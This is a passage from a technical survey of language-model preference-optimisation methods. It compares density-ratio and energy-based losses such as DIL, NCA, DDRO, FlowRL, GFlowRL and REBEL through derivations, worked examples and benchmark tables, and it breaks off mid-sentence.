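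### Hard and weak negatives compared

The two papers require different negatives because their sums weight strings differently. Chen and colleagues weight each string by its probability under the proposal. A recipe offered in reply to a question about tax has almost no probability under a competent language model, so it contributes almost nothing to their $Z$, and sampling it wastes computation. Hong and colleagues weight every string equally. Because irrelevant strings vastly outnumber relevant ones, their sum is finite only if the model gives the irrelevant strings extremely low scores.

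The energy-based policy weights strings by the reference policy, so its probabilities depend on responses that the reference policy might plausibly produce or that have very high rewards. This favours the first view. The fact that mismatched responses helped in the EPA experiments is therefore better evidence that they have a regularising effect than that the infinite sum is important.

The experiments agree that easy negatives work poorly by themselves. The lowest-weight rule performed worst in MC-PO, and mismatched responses alone did almost nothing in EPA. In EPA, the gradient for each negative in the set is proportional to its softmax probability, so negatives with higher scores have more influence. MC-PO applies a similar preference when it draws a negative, while EPA applies it only once, inside the loss.

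At $\beta = 0.01$, however, EPA reduces the weight of weak negatives slowly. With one rejected and two mismatched responses, every log ratio starts at zero, so all three have equal weight. A mismatched response has to become $e^{100}$ times less likely relative to the reference policy before its weight falls to about a third of what it would be at a log ratio of zero. For much of training, a large share of the gradient may therefore go into lowering the probability of responses the model would never have generated. This could be why six mismatched responses did worse than one.

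Hard negatives carry the opposite risk, since a response that the policy rates highly may be good. Chen and colleagues limit this risk by sampling only from responses ranked below the chosen one and discarding the runner-up. Sun's (2026) method, Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization, instead penalises an unranked response, the one the reference model produces by always picking the most likely next token. The penalty applies only while the policy gives the chosen response a lower probability than the rejected one. The method had higher length-adjusted win rates than DPO on AlpacaEval 2 for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and a 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model. However, because nobody had judged the penalised responses to be bad, the penalty could push the policy away from a good answer on prompts that the reference model already answers well.

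## Estimating the chosen-to-reference ratio directly

A contrastive loss compares responses to the same prompt, so it constrains only their relative probabilities. The alternative is to estimate, for each response separately, how much more common it is among the chosen responses than in the reference policy's output:

$$\rho^*(x, y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{chosen}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

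Statisticians call the chosen-to-reference ratio a density ratio. Its logarithm is the reward that makes the chosen distribution the optimal policy at $\beta = 1$. The ratio exists whether or not people's preferences fit the Bradley-Terry model.

### Direct Imitation Learning

Xiao and colleagues build a training method, Direct Imitation Learning (DIL), on this ratio. Having argued that RLHF imitates the chosen responses, they make that the explicit goal and minimise the reverse KL, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{chosen}})$. Adding and subtracting $\log \pi_{\text{ref}}$ turns this into maximising

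$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\log \rho^*(x, y)\big] - \mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

which is the RLHF objective at $\beta = 1$ with $\log \rho^*$ as the reward. The partition function for this reward is

$$Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \rho^*(x, y) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{chosen}}(y \mid x) = 1,$$

so there is nothing to estimate. The optimal policy satisfies $\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}} = \rho^*$. Training therefore needs no separate reward model and only has to fit the policy's own ratio, $\rho_\theta = \pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}}$, to $\rho^*$.

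A Bregman divergence measures how badly the two ratios disagree. Take a convex curve $h$ and draw its tangent at $\rho_\theta$. The divergence is the height of the curve above that tangent at $\rho^*$, which is zero only when the two ratios are equal. Averaged over the reference policy's responses, it is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[h(\rho^*) - h(\rho_\theta) - h'(\rho_\theta)(\rho^* - \rho_\theta)\big].$$

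We don't know $\rho^*$, but we don't need to. The term $h(\rho^*)$ does not depend on the policy, and because $\pi_{\text{ref}}\, \rho^* = \pi_{\text{chosen}}$, averaging $h'(\rho_\theta)\rho^*$ over reference responses is the same as averaging $h'(\rho_\theta)$ over chosen ones. This leaves

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[h'(\rho_\theta)\rho_\theta - h(\rho_\theta)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{chosen}}}\big[h'(\rho_\theta)\big],$$

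which samples can estimate. Xiao and colleagues try three curves:

| Loss | $h(\rho)$ | Average over chosen responses | Average over reference responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | $(\rho - 1)^2/2$ | $-\rho_\theta$ | $\rho_\theta^2/2$ |
| Binary cross-entropy | $\rho \log \rho - (1+\rho)\log(1+\rho)$ | $\log(1 + 1/\rho_\theta)$ | $\log(1 + \rho_\theta)$ |
| Unnormalised KL | $\rho \log \rho - \rho$ | $-\log \rho_\theta$ | $\rho_\theta$ |

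Least squares is the default loss. Binary cross-entropy trains a logistic classifier to tell chosen responses from reference ones. With genuine reference samples, minimising the unnormalised KL is the same as ordinary supervised fine-tuning. This is because the average of $\rho_\theta$ over those samples is the sum of the policy's probabilities, which is always 1, so only the $-\log \rho_\theta$ term on the chosen responses affects training.

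Training minimises a Bregman divergence between the fitted ratio and the true one. Xiao and colleagues say that fitting the ratio minimises the reverse KL to the chosen distribution, but the two objectives share only their optimum. When the Bregman divergence is the unnormalised KL, training minimises the forward KL. So if DIL has an advantage over fine-tuning, the direction of the divergence does not explain it.

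DPO fits the same scheme if ranking noise-contrastive estimation is used to estimate the ratio. With one reference sample and $\log \rho_\theta$ as the score, this method gives the DPO loss at $\beta = 1$. Xiao and colleagues write the result with a general $\beta$, but in their starting formula $\beta$ only divides the score, and it drops out when they substitute the ratio.

### Rejected responses as reference samples

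The derivation calls for samples from the reference policy. DIL uses the rejected responses instead, so the least-squares loss for a pair is

$$-\rho_\theta(x, y_w) + \tfrac{1}{2}\rho_\theta(x, y_l)^2.$$

With this substitution, each response's loss is lowest when its ratio equals $\pi_{\text{chosen}}/\pi_{\text{rejected}}$. In the example with three different-response pairs and a uniform reference policy, the chosen shares of A, B and C are 22/45, 15/45 and 8/45, and their rejected shares are 8/45, 15/45 and 22/45. The optimal ratios are therefore 2.75, 1 and 0.36, which average 1.37 under the reference policy. No policy can reach this optimum, because any normalised policy's ratios to the reference policy must average exactly 1.

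The policy has to compromise, and the compromise depends on the loss. Minimising each loss subject to the probabilities adding up to one gives:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen distribution | 49% | 33% | 18% |
| Least squares | 72% | 23% | 5% |
| Binary cross-entropy | 61% | 28% | 11% |
| Unnormalised KL | 63% | 27% | 10% |

All three overshoot the distribution that DIL is meant to imitate, and least squares overshoots it most. Every convex curve is guaranteed to lead to the same answer only if the policy can reach the target ratio.

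When both responses in a pair come from the reference policy, a response picked at random from the pair is a reference sample, so we can fix the problem by averaging the reference term over both responses. In the example, the chosen and rejected shares of A average to $\frac{1}{2}(22/45 + 8/45) = 1/3$, which is A's share under the reference policy, and all three losses are then lowest at the chosen distribution. Xiao and colleagues mention this option but use only the rejected responses, because they want to make those less likely, and they report that this works well in practice. That may be a good reason, but the method then no longer imitates the chosen distribution. In their main experiments, other models wrote the responses, so neither option samples from the reference policy.

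The experiments also depart from the theory by averaging the log-probability over the tokens of a response, which replaces $\rho_\theta$ with $\rho_\theta^{1/L}$ for a response of $L$ tokens. Xiao and colleagues do this to avoid a bias towards certain lengths, but it also keeps the numbers manageable. If each of 200 tokens becomes 5% more probable, $\rho_\theta$ is about 17,000, while the normalised ratio is 1.05. But to reach a target normalised ratio of 1.1, the policy would have to make the whole response about 190 million times more likely.

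### Ranking and binary estimation

Chen, He and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Contrastive Alignment of Language Models with Explicit Rewards*, start from data in which each of $K$ responses to a prompt has a numerical rating $r_i$. Their target is the energy-based policy for those ratings. Each response gets a weight $w_i = e^{r_i/\beta}/\sum_j e^{r_j/\beta}$, and the policy gives it a score $h_i = \log \rho_\theta(x, y_i)$. They propose two losses:

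$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{InfoNCA}} = -\sum_{i=1}^{K} w_i \log \frac{e^{h_i}}{\sum_j e^{h_j}},$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NCA}} = -\sum_{i=1}^{K} \left[ w_i \log \sigma(h_i) + \frac{1}{K} \log \sigma(-h_i) \right].$$

InfoNCA is ranking estimation, so its best score is $r/\beta$ plus any function of the prompt.

NCA uses binary noise-contrastive estimation, with the reference policy as the noise distribution. The true odds are $\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}} = e^{r/\beta}/Z(x)$, so the correct score is $r/\beta - \log Z(x)$, which fixes the offset. The log ratio of a language model to the reference policy can match this score because the language model's probabilities are already normalised.

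With two responses and $\beta$ close to zero, the better response gets all the weight. InfoNCA then becomes the DPO loss, while NCA becomes

$$-\log \sigma(h_w) - \tfrac{1}{2}\log \sigma(-h_w) - \tfrac{1}{2}\log \sigma(-h_l).$$

This is DIL's binary cross-entropy with the correction from the last section, because it uses both the chosen and the rejected response as reference samples. If both are in fact drawn from the reference distribution, the loss has its optimum at the chosen distribution.

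In practice, Chen and colleagues multiply the log ratio by a tuned coefficient, which has the same role as $\beta$ in DPO. For InfoNCA, the coefficient only changes how sharp the final policy is. For NCA, if the coefficient is not 1, the exponentiated scores no longer average 1 under the reference policy unless the policy equals the reference, so the policy again cannot reach the exact optimum.

### Why chosen responses become less likely

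During DPO training, the probability of the chosen responses often falls along with that of the rejected ones. This can happen because the loss depends only on the difference between their log ratios. Suppose the reference policy gives the chosen and the rejected response a probability of 0.2 each. One policy gives them 0.4 and 0.1, and another gives them 0.02 and 0.005. The chosen response is four times as likely as the rejected one under both policies, so at $\beta = 1$ both lower the DPO loss from 0.69 to 0.22. But the second policy gives 97.5% of its probability to responses outside the pair. The pairwise NCA loss starts at 1.39, falls to 1.16 for the first policy and rises to 2.46 for the second.

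That a loss permits a fall does not explain why it happens. Let $g_w$ and $g_l$ be the gradients of the two log-probabilities with respect to the model's parameters. A small step of plain gradient descent on the DPO loss changes the chosen response's log-probability in proportion to

$$\|g_w\|^2 - g_w \cdot g_l.$$

This is negative when the two gradients point in similar directions and the rejected response's gradient is large enough. Responses that share much of their wording tend to have similar gradients.

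Losses on the ratio itself do not prevent this at the start of training. Every ratio is then 1, and all the losses here raise the chosen response and lower the rejected one with equal weight, exactly as DPO does. They differ from DPO once probabilities have moved. The last column gives the two weights for the second policy above, where $\rho_w = 0.1$ and $\rho_l = 0.025$:

| Loss | Weight raising the chosen response | Weight lowering the rejected response | Weights for the second policy |
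|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, $\beta = 1$ | $\rho_l/(\rho_w + \rho_l)$ | $\rho_l/(\rho_w + \rho_l)$ | 0.20 and 0.20 |
| DIL, least squares | $\rho_w$ | $\rho_l^2$ | 0.10 and 0.0006 |
| DIL, binary cross-entropy | $1/(1 + \rho_w)$ | $\rho_l/(1 + \rho_l)$ | 0.91 and 0.024 |
| DIL, unnormalised KL | $1$ | $\rho_l$ | 1 and 0.025 |
| NCA, pairwise | $(1 - \rho_w/2)/(1 + \rho_w)$ | $\frac{1}{2}\rho_l/(1 + \rho_l)$ | 0.86 and 0.012 |

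DPO always pushes the chosen response's probability up and the rejected response's probability down with equal weight. With the other losses, the downward push fades as the rejected response becomes rare, and the upward push becomes the stronger of the two. The upward push is weakest with least squares, where it shrinks along with the chosen response's probability. NCA's upward push stops once the chosen response is twice as likely as under the reference policy.

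The measurements roughly agree. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, the chosen responses became less likely with DPO and more likely with NCA. Xiao and colleagues found that the likelihood of chosen responses still fell with DIL, but less than with DPO or SimPO, a variant of DPO without a reference policy.

When the chosen response loses probability, the policy improves if that probability moves to better answers outside the dataset. This is plausible for summaries, where DPO's outputs often beat the chosen ones. In maths, the chosen response is often a correct solution, and Chen and colleagues suspect that DPO does poorly there because it moves the policy away from that solution.

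### Results for DIL and NCA

Xiao and colleagues trained a Mistral model and a Llama 3 model on UltraFeedback pairs and tested them on GSM8K, among other benchmarks. KTO, in the table, trains on responses labelled individually as good or bad. SLiC and CPO are pairwise losses with an added fine-tuning term for the chosen response. The figures are percentages of problems solved:

| Method | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B |
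|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 28.13 | 46.32 |
| DPO | 21.76 | 38.67 |
| SimPO | 22.21 | 31.54 |
| KTO | 36.58 | 38.99 |
| SLiC | 33.74 | 48.82 |
| CPO | 33.06 | 46.93 |
| DIL, least squares | 32.19 | 48.98 |
| DIL, binary cross-entropy | 33.13 | 49.36 |
| DIL, unnormalised KL | 30.71 | 50.95 |

DIL avoids DPO's losses on both models, but so do SLiC and CPO. With Llama, default DIL solves only about two more of the 1,319 test problems than SLiC, and with Mistral, three other methods beat it. This suggests that keeping the chosen responses likely is what helps, and that a plain fine-tuning term may do this about as well as a density ratio. No curve is best on both models, since the unnormalised KL is the best of the three DIL variants on Llama and the worst on Mistral. On MATH, a set of competition problems, every method solved 5.1% or fewer, so the small differences there are weak evidence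 for any method.

On summaries and dialogue, with a 2.8-billion-parameter model and GPT-4 as the judge, DIL had the highest win rates:

| Method | Summaries, against starting model | Summaries, against chosen response | Dialogue, against starting model | Dialogue, against chosen response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 71.22% | 57.58% | 69.32% | 59.35% |
| CPO | 73.13% | 58.89% | 72.30% | 63.39% |
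| DIL | 75.47% | 60.25% | 73.32% | 65.02% |

DIL leads CPO by one to two and a half points, and Xiao and colleagues report no error bars for either set of results. Because the starting model had already trained on the chosen responses, DIL's gains probably come more from training against the rejected responses than from better imitation.

Chen and colleagues tested NCA on UltraInteract, a set of preference pairs for reasoning tasks. Averaged over eight benchmarks, a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model scored 24.5 before training, 25.5 after DPO and 35.7 after NCA. For the larger Mixtral 8×7B, the corresponding scores were 56.3, 50.1 and 57.9.

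Most of the 7-billion-parameter model's large gain comes from two sets of simple word problems, on which accuracy rose from 26.9% to 65.3% and from 35.8% to 74.3%. On HumanEval, a coding test, NCA did slightly worse than the starting model, while DPO did better. Only the larger model had already been fine-tuned on UltraInteract's chosen responses, so the smaller one may have improved largely because NCA made those responses more likely, as fine-tuning would have. A run with fine-tuning alone would have tested this. On the larger model, NCA scored 1.6 points above the starting model and nearly eight above DPO.

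With ratings for four responses per prompt, both losses did better than DPO on MT-Bench, scoring 7.63 for InfoNCA and 7.52 for NCA against 7.34. Human judges preferred NCA's outputs to DPO's in 59.4% of comparisons. But they also preferred a version of DPO that paired the best response with each of the other three to standard DPO in 58.1% of comparisons, so using more of the responses may account for much of NCA's gain.

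### Other ratio losses and an outside test

A method can fit a ratio and still rely on the Bradley-Terry assumption. *Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution* (Kim, Bae and colleagues, 2025) uses Bregman divergences to fit the odds between the two responses in a pair. The logistic divergence gives DPO. Other divergences have the same optimum and change only how much each pair counts, and training can still make both responses less likely. On dialogue with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, DPO's outputs beat the chosen responses 48.5% of the time. Two other standard divergences gave 48.5% and 50.5%, and one that Kim and colleagues designed gave 57.0%. *BSO* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) extends this approach to data with safety labels by subtracting a penalty from the reward of unsafe responses, and it also models helpfulness with Bradley-Terry.

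Higuchi and Suzuki (2025) avoid the Bradley-Terry assumption in *Direct Density Ratio Optimization* (DDRO). Their method instead assumes that the reference policy is a mixture of the chosen and rejected distributions, with the same proportions for every prompt. They prove that, under suitable conditions, the policy approaches the chosen distribution as the data grow, whatever form people's preferences take. However, supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses has the same property. Matching the chosen distribution also doesn't preserve preferences that Bradley-Terry can't express. For example, if three responses form a cycle of equally strong preferences and all pairs are equally common, the chosen distribution is uniform over the three, so the cycle can't be recovered from it.

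For a mixture in equal parts, the DDRO loss for one chosen and one rejected response is, up to a constant,

$$-\log \rho_\theta(x, y_w) - \log\big(2 - \rho_\theta(x, y_l)\big).$$

The second term goes to infinity as the rejected response approaches twice its reference probability. In a 200-token response, this takes an average rise in probability of only 0.35% per token. Higuchi and Suzuki saw sudden spikes in the gradient and suppressed them by passing each example's loss through another function. With this change, DDRO roughly matched or slightly beat DPO on five benchmarks, even though it did not use information about which responses belonged together.

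Takahashi, Iwata and colleagues (2026), in *Relative Density Ratio Optimization for Stable and Statistically Consistent Model Alignment*, point out that the fix invalidates the proof. Their method, RDRO, makes the same mixture assumption but fits the ratio of the chosen distribution to the mixture, which can't exceed 2 when the mixture's two parts have equal weight. With equal weights, their loss is identical to the pairwise NCA loss with a coefficient of 1, although they derive it differently. Their experiments therefore test NCA's loss as well as DDRO.

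They trained four instruction-tuned models with three random seeds each. The table gives length-adjusted percentage win rates against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval after training on a dataset with equal numbers of chosen and rejected responses. Only DPO and SimPO used the pairing of chosen with rejected responses.

| Method | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Qwen 2.5 3B | Llama 3 3B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
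| DPO | 7.1 | 12.4 | 10.1 | 16.0 |
| SimPO | 6.6 | 12.6 | 9.8 | 15.9 |
| KTO | 5.3 | 8.2 | 12.8 | 13.9 |
| DDRO | 5.2 | 8.5 | 12.5 | 17.3 |
| RDRO | 5.3 | 8.8 | 12.7 | 17.1 |

RDRO and DDRO are nearly tied here. On another dataset, in which each prompt had only a chosen or only a rejected response, RDRO led on all four models. On the largest, it scored 17.3%, against 15.7% for DDRO and 9.3% for KTO. Takahashi and colleagues describe RDRO as matching or beating the pairwise methods on the larger models. But DPO leads RDRO by 3.6 points on the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and trails it by 2.7 on the Llama model of the same size, so the model family seems to matter more than the size. All methods used the same learning rate, which may have suited some better than others.

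## Turning the energy into a model that generates text

DPO, DIL and the other direct methods train a language model, which can generate text as soon as training ends. A separate reward model can only score existing text. Combined with the reference policy, it defines the energy-based policy, but it can't generate responses from that policy. Blondel, Sander and colleagues (2025), in *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models*, describe it as a paradox that RLHF's optimum has a known formula, yet developers still run reinforcement learning to get a model that behaves like it. The alternatives to reinforcement learning are to sample from the formula each time a prompt arrives, or to fit a language model to it by regression.

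### Sampling when the prompt arrives

Resampling starts with $N$ responses from the reference policy. Each gets the weight $\exp(r/\beta)$, and the procedure returns one of them with probability proportional to its weight. Suppose four draws in the example with a uniform reference policy give B, C, A and C. At $\beta = 1$ their weights are 2, 1, 4 and 1, which add up to 8. The procedure then returns A half the time, B a quarter of the time and one of the two copies of C a quarter of the time. Averaging over every possible set of draws gives these probabilities:

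| Draws per prompt | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 2 | 44% | 33% | 23% |
| 4 | 50% | 32% | 18% |
| Unlimited | 57% | 29% | 14% |

With two draws, the procedure produces the chosen distribution described earlier for pairs of independent reference samples. A labeller who follows the Bradley-Terry model picks between two samples with the same probabilities as this procedure at $\beta = 1$, so labelling such a pair is equivalent to one resampling step with $N = 2$.

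Resampling can only return responses already drawn from the reference policy. In the earlier example, where a response has reference probability 0.001 and weight 10,000, resampling from 100 draws returns that response about 9% of the time, while the energy-based policy would produce it 91% of the time. Rejection sampling avoids this error if we know the highest possible reward, $r_{\max}$. It draws one response, keeps it with probability $\exp((r - r_{\max})/\beta)$ and otherwise tries again. This produces an exact sample from the energy-based policy, but takes about 909 draws on average in this example.

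A Markov chain doesn't need to know the highest reward. One simple version keeps a current response $y$, draws a candidate $y'$ from the reference policy and moves to it with probability

$$\min\left(1,\ \exp\left(\frac{r(x, y') - r(x, y)}{\beta}\right)\right).$$

The partition function cancels because the rule compares only two responses. In the three-response example, the chain always accepts a move from C to A, but accepts a move from A to C only a quarter of the time. In the long run it visits A four times as often as C, which matches the ratio of their probabilities under the model.

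The chain can need a very large number of steps to approximate the target. In the case with the rare response, it takes about 1,000 steps to reach that response and then stays there for about 10,000, and every step generates a complete response. Blondel and colleagues point out that such samplers are hard to run in parallel, and that people stop them before they converge, so the samples are not truly independent draws from the target.

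All these methods repeat their computation for every prompt. Dai and Du describe fine-tuning as doing the computation for inference during training instead. They also treat several common uses of extra computation, such as choosing among sampled responses or revising a draft, as searches for low energy. Choosing the highest-scoring response differs from resampling because it ignores the probabilities that the energy assigns to the other responses.

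### Distillation by reverse KL

A language model $\pi_\theta$ can learn to match the energy-based policy by minimising the reverse KL, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi^*)$. Written with the policy's ratio to the reference policy, $\rho_\theta = \pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}}$, this is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\log \rho_\theta(x, y) - r(x, y)/\beta\big] + \log Z(x).$$

The last term doesn't depend on $\theta$, so it has no gradient. Differentiating the rest gives

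$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\Big[\big(\log \rho_\theta(x, y) - r(x, y)/\beta\big)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\Big].$$

Every term in this expression can be computed from the policy's own samples. A gradient step on it is a step of KL-penalised reinforcement learning, so Blondel and colleagues describe this training as distilling an energy-based model into an autoregressive one.

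Korbak and colleagues (2022) interpret $\pi^*$ as a Bayesian posterior. Under this interpretation, $\log Z$ is the log evidence, and the RLHF objective divided by $\beta$ is a lower bound on it. Maximising that bound over a restricted family of distributions is variational inference, a standard way to approximate an intractable posterior. The KL penalty then follows from choosing the posterior as the target, whereas someone who starts from reward maximisation has to add it separately.

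The drawback is that the policy must keep generating new responses throughout training, and it learns only from those responses. A high-reward response that it never generates contributes nothing to the estimated gradient.

### Distillation by forward KL

Forward KL, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi^* \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$, averages over the energy-based policy, from which we cannot easily sample. Importance sampling replaces its samples with weighted ones from a proposal $q$, which can be the reference policy or a recent version of the trained policy. The update direction is

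$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim q}\left[\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp(r(x, y)/\beta)}{Z(x)\, q(y \mid x)}\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right].$$

This is a distributional policy gradient. *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Based Sequential Models* (2019) describes the two kinds of model involved. An autoregressive model is a policy that chooses one symbol at a time, and an energy-based model gives whole sequences unnormalised scores. The update resembles ordinary reinforcement learning with the importance weight as the reward. But when the samples come from $\pi_\theta$, this reward is not fixed, because the weight is $\pi^*/\pi_\theta$, which falls as the policy becomes more likely to produce the response.

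In the three-response example, the reference policy starts with equal scores for A, B and C. Minimizing forward KL initially changes these scores in proportion to 0.24, −0.05 and −0.19, as in the earlier fit to an expert's responses. Minimizing reverse KL initially changes them in proportion to 0.23, 0 and −0.23. Both objectives have the same optimum, but only forward KL lowers B's score at first.

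A wrong value of $Z$ changes only the size of the step for a single prompt, but across prompts it also changes their relative influence. A prompt whose $Z$ we underestimate by a factor of 11 gets 11 times the weight it should. One remedy is to divide the weights by their sum within each group of samples. If the samples come from the reference policy, the normalised weights equal the probabilities in the resampling step, so training with forward KL and these weights is, on average, supervised fine-tuning on resampled responses. With four samples per prompt, this training would teach the policy to produce A 50% of the time instead of 57%.

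### Regression and the role of the constant

The formula for the energy-based policy also gives every response a target for its log-ratio reward, which is the reward minus $\beta \log Z(x)$. Regression fits this target with a squared error, as Cheng and colleagues' loss does:

$$\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} - r(x, y) + \beta\, c(x)\right)^2,$$

where $c(x)$ stands for $\log Z(x)$ or whatever replaces it. The responses can come from any source, including an old dataset, so this method doesn't require the policy to generate text during training.

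If the loss is zero for every possible response, $c$ must equal $\log Z$, because no other value lets the policy's probabilities add up to one. On a fixed dataset, a wrong $c$ gives the policy wrong targets. When the responses come from the current policy, however, $c$ has no effect on the average gradient. It enters as

$$c(x)\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big],$$

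up to a constant factor, and this expectation is always zero. What remains is proportional to the reverse-KL gradient. In that setting, $c$ is what reinforcement learning calls a baseline: it can make the gradient more or less noisy without changing its average direction.

### Learning the constant with a network

*FlowRL* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) trains a small network to predict $\log Z$ from the prompt. The network has three layers, and its input is the average of the language model's internal representations of the prompt. The loss is the regression loss above, which comes from generative flow networks, or GFlowNets, where it is called "trajectory balance". GFlowNets learn to produce objects with probability proportional to a reward. The paper proves that the expected gradient of this loss matches that of reverse KL.

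FlowRL also reweights responses that came from a slightly older version of the policy, and divides the log ratio by the response's length so that long responses don't dominate the loss. Without the reweighting, average accuracy on six maths benchmarks fell from 35.63% to 26.71%.

Dividing by length also changes the target. If all responses have $L$ tokens, the loss is lowest at the energy-based policy with temperature $\beta/L$. Zhu and colleagues multiply the reward by 15, which corresponds to $\beta = 1/15$, so the effective temperature for 1,000-token responses is 1/15,000. At that temperature, with a reward for correct answers, the optimal policy would almost never give a wrong answer, but it would keep the relative frequencies of correct solutions from the reference policy.

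FlowRL's main baselines are two reinforcement-learning methods, PPO and GRPO. GRPO samples several responses to a prompt and compares their rewards. With a 32-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model, FlowRL averaged 48.39% on the maths benchmarks, against 43.25% for PPO and 38.34% for GRPO. With a 7-billion-parameter model, its lead was smaller, and it scored ten points below GRPO on the AMC 2023 benchmark. FlowRL also scored nearly twice as high as PPO for the variety of its solutions to competition problems, as rated by a language model.

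Zhu and colleagues attribute the gains to matching the reward distribution instead of maximising reward. This contrast applies to reinforcement learning without a KL penalty. With a penalty of matching strength, reinforcement learning has the same optimum as trajectory balance. The comparison therefore depends partly on how strongly the baselines penalise divergence from the reference policy. One could test the explanation by comparing the methods at the same effective temperature.

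### Replacing the network with noise or a group average

The learned network may contribute nothing. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *GFlowRL*, replaced its output with random numbers from a normal distribution with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 1. Average maths accuracy was 36.19%, slightly above FlowRL's 35.63%. They attribute this to the short training run, in which the policy starts from a pretrained model but the network has to learn $\log Z$ from scratch in a few hundred steps.

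A simpler explanation is that the constant adds nothing to the gradient on average. For fresh samples from the policy, replacing even a perfect estimate of $\log Z$ with random noise would not change the average gradient. In FlowRL this holds only approximately, because responses differ in length and some come from an older policy.

Noise in the constant can still make training unstable. In a public log of a FlowRL run, Liu and colleagues found gradient norms above one million in 55 of 421 steps, whereas GRPO's averaged 0.24. Their own method, GFlowRL, removes the network and uses an average over the $G$ responses that the policy has already generated for the prompt:

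$$c(x) = \frac{1}{G} \sum_{i=1}^{G} \left( \frac{r(x, y_i)}{\beta} - \log \frac{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_i \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i \mid x)} \right),$$

where $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the version of the policy that generated them. Training treats this value as a constant.

Liu and colleagues call the constant a Monte Carlo estimate of $\log Z$, but its expected value is the RLHF objective divided by $\beta$, which equals $\log Z$ minus $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{old}} \,\|\, \pi^*)$. In the three-response example, it starts at 0.693 on average, below the true $\log Z$ of 0.847, and equals $\log Z$ only once the policy reaches its target. The shortfall does little harm because the constant works as a baseline. Liu and colleagues compare it to the group average that GRPO subtracts from its rewards.

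The table gives results for 7-billion-parameter models, with accuracy in per cent and a competition rating for Codeforces:

| Method | Six maths benchmarks | LiveCodeBench | Codeforces rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 31.98 | 35.10 | 1403 |
| GRPO | 32.48 | 32.75 | 1314 |
| FlowRL | 35.63 | 37.43 | 1549 |
| GFlowRL | 40.92 | 38.62 | 1646 |

The PPO, GRPO and FlowRL figures are identical in the two papers, so Liu and colleagues seem to have reused them instead of rerunning the methods. Small differences in set-up could explain part of GFlowRL's lead.

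GFlowRL uses clipping to limit how much any one response's distance from its target can add to the loss. Without clipping, maths accuracy fell to 37.02%. Liu and colleagues say they set the limits to leave more room for raising probabilities than for lowering them, but the formula as printed does the opposite, because its signs apply the tighter limit to responses whose probability should rise.

GFlowRL trained successfully on two larger Qwen 3 models, which activate only part of their network for each token, while FlowRL failed to converge. On the 30-billion-parameter model, GFlowRL averaged 78.32% on maths, compared with 75.78% for GRPO and 74.52% for the starting model. On the 235-billion-parameter model, GFlowRL averaged 83.35% after 30 training steps and GRPO 82.40% after 100, compared with 81.29% for the starting model. This is good evidence that GFlowRL works at scale, but its gain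 over GRPO was smaller with the stronger starting model.

### Removing the constant by differences

Like Srinivasan and Knottenbelt's regression for control tasks, Gao, Chang and colleagues' *REBEL* (2024) fits differences in reward, which cancels $\log Z$. It applies to language models and image generators. For responses $y$ and $y'$, the REBEL loss is

$$\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_t(y \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y' \mid x)}{\pi_t(y' \mid x)} - \big(r(x, y) - r(x, y')\big)\right)^2.$$

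The policy $\pi_t$ from the previous round replaces a fixed reference policy. One response in each pair comes from $\pi_t$, and the other can come from $\pi_t$ or from a dataset. After each round, the new policy generates the next set of responses.

An exact fit gives $\pi_{t+1} \propto \pi_t \exp(r/\beta)$, which is a step of mirror descent, a classical optimisation method. Repeated steps multiply the reward's effect. In the three-response example, two exact rounds at $\beta = 1$ give the same policy as one round at $\beta = 0.5$, with A at 76%. Each round penalises divergence only from the previous policy, so over many rounds the policy can move far from its starting point unless the reward itself includes a penalty for this.

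Gao and colleagues prove that if every regression succeeds, the final policy performs about as well as any policy whose responses the collected data cover. They also show that natural policy gradient, an older reinforcement-learning method, amounts to solving each regression approximately with a single step. In practice, REBEL is simpler than PPO because it needs no critic, the network that PPO trains to predict rewards. PPO must keep four large models in memory: the policy, the reference policy, the critic and the reward model.

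REBEL outperformed PPO and DPO on a summarisation task with a 6.9-billion-parameter model. An 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model trained with REBEL reached a length-adjusted win rate of 30.1% on AlpacaEval 2 and a score of 8.16 on MT-Bench.

There is some evidence against difference losses for reasoning tasks. Averaging the squared difference over all pairs in a group of responses is equivalent to measuring the variance of the $\log Z$ that each response implies. Liu and colleagues tried a loss based on this variance and found that it barely improved on the starting model. But at the start of each update, this loss has the same gradient, up to scale, as the squared error around the group average at the core of GFlowRL. The two methods' results must therefore differ for some other reason, such as the clipping, the length normalisation or the later steps on the same samples.

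### Making the constant exact

Quantile reward policy optimisation (QRPO), the rank-based method from Matrenok and colleagues, replaces a response's reward with its quantile, the share of reference responses that score no higher:

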